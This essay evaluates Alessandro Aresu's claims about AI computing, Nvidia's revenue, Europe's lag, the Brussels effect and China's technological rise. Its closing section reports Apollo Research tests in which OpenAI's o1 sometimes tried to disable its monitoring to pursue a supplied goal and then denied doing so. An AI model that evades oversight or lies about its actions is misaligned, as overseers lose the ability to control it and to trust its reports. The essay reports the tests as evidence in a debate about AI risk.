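According to *Liberty Times*, McCandlish still considers computing important for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

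progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

Doubling the computing alone would speed up progress by about 37%. Tadepalli concludes that once the likely growth in Anthropic's research computing is included, AI's help with the research explains less than half of the company's recent acceleration. The evaluation group METR estimated 80%. The exponents are assumptions, but he argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Aresu's claim therefore holds up best on who can take part, because a company without a great deal of computing can't do the experiments, even if it could afford the final training run.

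Data may account for more of the progress than "partly" suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained small language models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 in McCandlish's figure, so the balance between data and recipes may be different for full-size models. The result is still consistent with the book's placing of Li beside Huang.

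### Nvidia's results since 2024

Aresu's commercial evidence has held up well. He told Reda in 2024 that Nvidia would take in 100 billion that year from data centres, a business that had not existed fifteen years before. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. This was about 93% of its total revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia has kept growing even though politics has closed off the huge Chinese market. It expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, a forecast that assumes no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

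Revenue is good evidence of demand but poor evidence of what made AI better, because many of the chips run finished models for users or do work unrelated to the leading models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Sales would also be high in a bubble. Aresu answered that the dot-com bubble had not eroded American economic, political or technological power. That is a reasonable point about states, but investors could still lose money.

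The evidence on concentration is mixed. The capital needed has grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. But the largest cloud companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales has fallen. They bought $60.1 billion of these products in the latest quarter, about 56% of the total, while the growth rates in secwatch.observer's summary imply a share of about 69% a year earlier. Purchases by newer cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses have grown faster. The shift is somewhat smaller than it seems, because newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius rent much of their capacity to Microsoft and Meta.

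In 2024 Aresu described Microsoft as the effective owner of OpenAI, with a 49% stake, and said that OpenAI could not operate without it. But after a reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, and OpenAI was also buying computing from Oracle and Amazon.

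## Europe, China and the risks of AI

Aresu argues that power over AI comes from factories, chips and capital. Europe has few advanced chip factories and little venture capital, so by his argument it can't expect much of that power. When Reda asked him in 2024 whether Europe still had room for a significant role, he said it did not.

### Europe's missing companies

Aresu first argued that a few hundred million Europeans can't count for as much as billions of people in industrialised countries with reasonable schools, and that expecting otherwise is close to racism. He added that the supply chains have become established in East Asia. Europe stopped making smartphones after Apple "killed" Nokia, and it has no Samsung and nothing like Taiwan's network of universities and factories. Finally, he said that American investors funded innovative companies while Europeans put their money into property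 and safer businesses.

Aresu's population argument is his weakest. The EU has about 450 million people and the United States about 340 million, while Taiwan, one of his examples, has 23 million. Aresu would answer that the United States attracts talent from everywhere, which Europe can't do because it lacks competitive companies. If so, companies and capital explain the gap, and population adds little to the explanation.

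Aresu has good evidence for his point about capital. Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which he cites, found that the largest European cloud provider had 2% of the EU market. In 2026 the French AI company Mistral raised $830 million for data centres. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, according to Start Magazine's *All negotiations between Meta and Anthropic regarding data centers*. But private investment can't fully explain Europe's lag. In 2024, private AI investment was over $19 billion in Europe and $9.3 billion in China, according to figures the trade magazine *Making Pharma Industry* printed with a 2025 interview of Aresu. Yet China was far ahead of Europe in producing leading models.

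Aresu also told Reda that countries which have left their defence to the United States for decades can't side with China or do as they please. This dependence extends to software. In 2026, intervention by the Trump administration led to a complete block on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers around the world got them back only after the company and the government agreed on new security measures, Start Magazine reported.

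Aresu's proposals are modest. He says Europe should train people well and attract more of them, as DeepMind did in London. It should also identify the industrial niches where it still matters, such as advanced electronics, industrial gases and chemicals, then invest in them and regulate them less. He also mentions Lidl, the German supermarket chain, whose parent company built a cloud service for its own shops and now sells it to others.

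Owning a niche doesn't guarantee Europe the power to use it. ASML holds Europe's best niche, but the Dutch government restricted the company's exports under American pressure. Aresu seems aware of this problem, since he told L'Unione Sarda that Europe has some outstanding companies but "is not a true political actor".

In 2020 Aresu used the term "political capitalism" to describe what Washington and Beijing were doing. By 2026 he was saying that Europe needed it too, instead of a naive liberalism, according to Lara Translate's *I want to delegate invoices and paperwork to AI, not human interaction*, a summary of a conversation for the podcast company Chora Media. He also recalled IRI, the state holding company through which Italy once ran much of its industry. The summary is machine-made, so its wording isn't reliably his.

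### Does a shrinking market end the Brussels effect?

Aresu told Reda that theories of the Brussels effect are wrong, and a waste of time and energy that will speed up Europe's decline. He argued that Europe grows more slowly than other regions, which makes its market less important, so it can't guide the world's choices. In 2025 he was slightly milder, telling *Making Pharma Industry* that Europe's focus on rules was "not necessarily harmful, but pointless".

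Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the phrase "Brussels effect" in 2012 and made the full case for it in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She sets out five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it costly to treat Europe separately. When all five hold, a company adopts the European standard everywhere because one version is cheaper than two. Foreign governments may later copy the rule, sometimes at the request of companies that already follow it.

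Europe's falling share of the world economy doesn't by itself refute this. A company deciding whether to stay in Europe compares the profit it makes there with the cost of obeying the rules, and growth in India changes neither. At market exchange rates, the EU's share of world output fell from about 25% in 2008 to under 18% in 2024, partly because the euro weakened, but its economy grew from about $16 trillion to $19 trillion.

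Aresu could have made a better argument from the scarcity of chips. An AI model needs chips for every answer, so a company that leaves Europe can sell the same capacity elsewhere. The size of demand in the rest of the world therefore matters for AI in a way it does not for ordinary software, where another copy costs almost nothing and serving Europe takes nothing away from other customers.

The condition about separate treatment is also in doubt. Apple gave the iPhone a standard USB-C port worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, because making two phones would have been wasteful. But software is easy to divide by region. When another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, it did so only in the EU. Meta withheld some of its AI models from Europe that year, citing unpredictable regulation.

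Few companies, however, would train a second leading model just for Europe, so EU rules on how developers test and document their models could still spread. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, while Meta refused. So Aresu's flat rejection goes too far, though the effect is probably weaker for AI services than for phones.

Bradford also disputes that regulation explains Europe's lag. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she blames fragmented markets, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. Aresu also lists two of these, capital and talent. If Bradford is right about the causes, cutting rules would help less than Aresu expects. The European Commission has nonetheless moved some way towards his position, proposing in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's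 requirements for high-risk systems.

### From "in difficulty" to "has won"

Around 2022–23, L'Unione Sarda asked Aresu how the contest between the United States and China would end. He said the outcome would be clear in a few decades. He added that China was "in difficulty" because of its slowing economy, its relations with its neighbours, its demography and the tension between ideology and technological development. In 2025 he published *La Cina ha vinto* (China Has Won).

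He doesn't seem to have explained the change in public, and he may not think there was much of one. In 2024 he already told Reda that China was the world's manufacturing superpower, though he also mentioned its property crisis. In 2025 he told *Making Pharma Industry* that China was an industrial power "far superior" to the United States, but that he found it hard to imagine either side gaining definitive leadership. The second claim is odd given the title of his book that year, unless "won" means something limited.

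The phrase comes from Michael Froman, a former US trade representative who now heads the Council on Foreign Relations. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that China had won, at least for now, the fight over who sets the rules of the world economy. He meant that the United States had taken up the protectionism, subsidies and limits on foreign investment that it used to criticise in China. Aresu had made a very similar argument in 2020. The US government went further in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

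In a favourable review that misnames the author "Dario Aresu", the economic historian Andrea Giuntini (2026) reads the book as making a larger claim, that China has won in technology and industry, though not militarily or ideologically. Winning here means being structurally better able to steer the world's technological development. In this reading, the Chinese learned from the American example that innovation needs planning and a close link between the state and industry. Giuntini also notes that Aresu acknowledges China's debt, ageing population, social tensions and remaining dependence on foreign technology.

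Aresu tells the story through Wang Huning, a political scientist who has advised three Chinese leaders. In 1988 Wang spent six months in the United States, visiting universities and companies and taking notes on consumption and homelessness. He turned the trip into a book, *America against America* (1991), which Chinese officials still read to understand the United States. In 1995 he left academia for the Party's central staff. According to *China has won*, Lara Translate's automatic summary of a lecture Aresu gave at the Archiginnasio library in Bologna, Wang was struck by a Chicago science museum that even had free parking, and he concluded that America's true adversary was itself.

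Choosing Wang lets Aresu show the rivalry as a Chinese strategist might see it, and it suits the book's chapter on the "war for talent". Much of American AI depends on researchers born in China, so the United States damages itself if it drives them away. Giuntini thinks the book's great open question is where these people will want to live. The lecture summary cites about 277,000 Chinese students at American universities in one academic year.

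Perulli, who had praised Aresu's 2022 book and criticised parts of the next one, was harsher about this one. In *La Cina ha vinto?* (2025), he compared its succession of powerful people to the television series *Dynasty*. Aresu dedicates the book to the Chinese researchers and workers who made our digital life possible, but Perulli objected that it leaves out the workers who assemble smartphones in Shenzhen and live in dormitories, the migrants without full rights in the cities, whom he puts at 300 million, and the young unemployed. He also complained that six pages on Taiwan recount old debating contests between Chinese and Taiwanese universities while preparations for a real war go on.

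Most of this shows that the victory was expensive but doesn't refute it. Perulli's request for stories of failure is a stronger objection to the thesis. He mentions *neijuan*, the exhausting competition in which Chinese companies keep undercutting one another. A country can lead the world in output while many of its manufacturers lose money, and a book about the successful ones won't show how long that can last.

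According to the Bologna summary, China's victory is partial and perhaps temporary. China is ageing and India is younger, and the authoritarian system may one day have to choose between prosperity and demands for freedom. These are largely the difficulties Aresu listed in 2022–23. If the summary is accurate, his view of China's weaknesses has changed less than the title suggests, but he now thinks China has achieved more despite them.

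### The thesis and AI hardware

AI chips are a hard test for the book, but a fair one, because Aresu says computing infrastructure matters most. Santelli (2026), in *Primato globale sull'IA la Cina vicina al sorpasso*, reported that Stanford University's annual study found China had almost closed the American lead in AI models.

The hardware gap is much wider. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that, among 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance and China 15%. The data cover only part of the world's machines, and Chinese owners may disclose less than American ones, but a fivefold gap makes it hard to argue that China has won.

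Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C processors, each with about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, according to Global Neighbours' *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions*. Together they equal about 128 Blackwell chips, or nearly 1.8 times Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same generation. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system draws 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's. China can supply the electricity more easily than the chips, and this design needs three times as many chips for each unit of computing.

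According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips in 2025. A 2026 *New York Times* article, which Start Magazine summarised, described a new DeepSeek model optimised for Huawei's chips. That model may use the chips only to answer users, which is easier than training because a company can divide the requests among many small groups of chips. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and one fault can halt them all. The new model therefore suggests that China can run AI services on its own chips, but it is weak evidence that China can train the next leading model on them.

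Chinese companies still take risks to get American hardware. Start Magazine reported in 2026 that a Thai company was suspected of smuggling servers with Nvidia chips into China, and that Alibaba was reportedly among the buyers. It also reported that Nvidia, under pressure from the Trump administration, had cut more than half of its authorised customers for AI chips in Asia, which worsened a shortage of advanced processors in China.

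Aresu publishes much of his 2026 writing in a newsletter named after political capitalism. In one piece, he argues that Chinese suppliers such as Lens Technology, which makes glass and casings, and Innoscience, which makes chips that control electric power, remain central to Apple and even to Nvidia. Start Magazine lists the piece on its page for *Zhilin Yang, who is the Chinese drummer and creator of Kimi*, Aresu's profile of the founder of the AI company Moonshot. So China has a hold on parts of the American supply chain, though it lacks the most advanced processors. Froman's claim about rules looks right, and so does a claim about manufacturing. But Giuntini reads the book as saying that China is better at steering technology as a whole, and that is not true of AI hardware in 2026.

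### Rebellious machines and apocalyptic talk

When L'Unione Sarda asked about unwanted developments in technology, Aresu said he saw no imminent danger of technology "rebelling" as in the *Terminator* films. He thought it was more important for a community to support its own technology companies, and that it was a mistake to regulate first and develop later.

In late 2024 Aresu told Reda that companies use apocalyptic thinking to distract people from every other problem. He said that focusing on a single gigantic danger also lets a company claim that only it knows how to deal with that danger and must be left free to act. In 2025 he said that people in Silicon Valley would keep announcing "decisive dates", such as 2027, only to make money.

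He doesn't dismiss the imagery altogether. He told Reda that a data centre does look a little like the end of the world, with almost no people inside and machines that need water. Science fiction can remind us how much electricity and water digital life consumes.

Companies have given Aresu some grounds for suspicion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 for a licensing agency for powerful AI while the company was lobbying in Brussels to soften the AI Act. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and many of those who warn of catastrophe have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who appears in Aresu's 2024 book, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. "2027" may refer to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from spring 2025, whose lead author had left OpenAI and been ready to give up valuable shares rather than promise not to criticise it.

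In 2026 Aresu closely followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon classified the company as a supply chain risk. If Anthropic talked about danger only to be left alone, it would probably not have chosen a fight with its own government. But Start Magazine noted that users disappointed with OpenAI's closeness to the government were moving to Anthropic's Claude, so the stand also benefited Anthropic commercially.

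Safety tests offer some direct evidence on AI rebellion. In December 2024 OpenAI published results from Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested its o1 model for scheming. The researchers gave the model a goal, pressed it strongly to pursue that goal, and led it to believe that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down if it acted on the goal. In about 5% of trials, o1 tried to disable the monitoring. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it usually denied having done anything.

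The behaviour in these tests fell short of *Terminator*. The setting was artificial, the researchers supplied the goal, and Apollo thought o1 too limited as an agent for such behaviour to end in catastrophe. The tests don't refute Aresu's remark, which dates from around 2022–23 and concerned only imminent danger. But his threshold for danger was open revolt, and an agent can do serious damage without revolting if it pursues an ordinary task too stubbornly and hides what it did. Loss of control therefore belongs with energy and labour among the concrete problems he wants people to watch, rather than being a distraction from them.

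The tests also bear on Aresu's suspicion of the companies. OpenAI published an outside group's unflattering findings about its own product, which is hard to describe as a distraction from real problems. But it did so by choice and could have withheld them. A legal duty to report limits that choice. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU without undue delay. This requirement is an example of the European rule-making that Aresu considers pointless.
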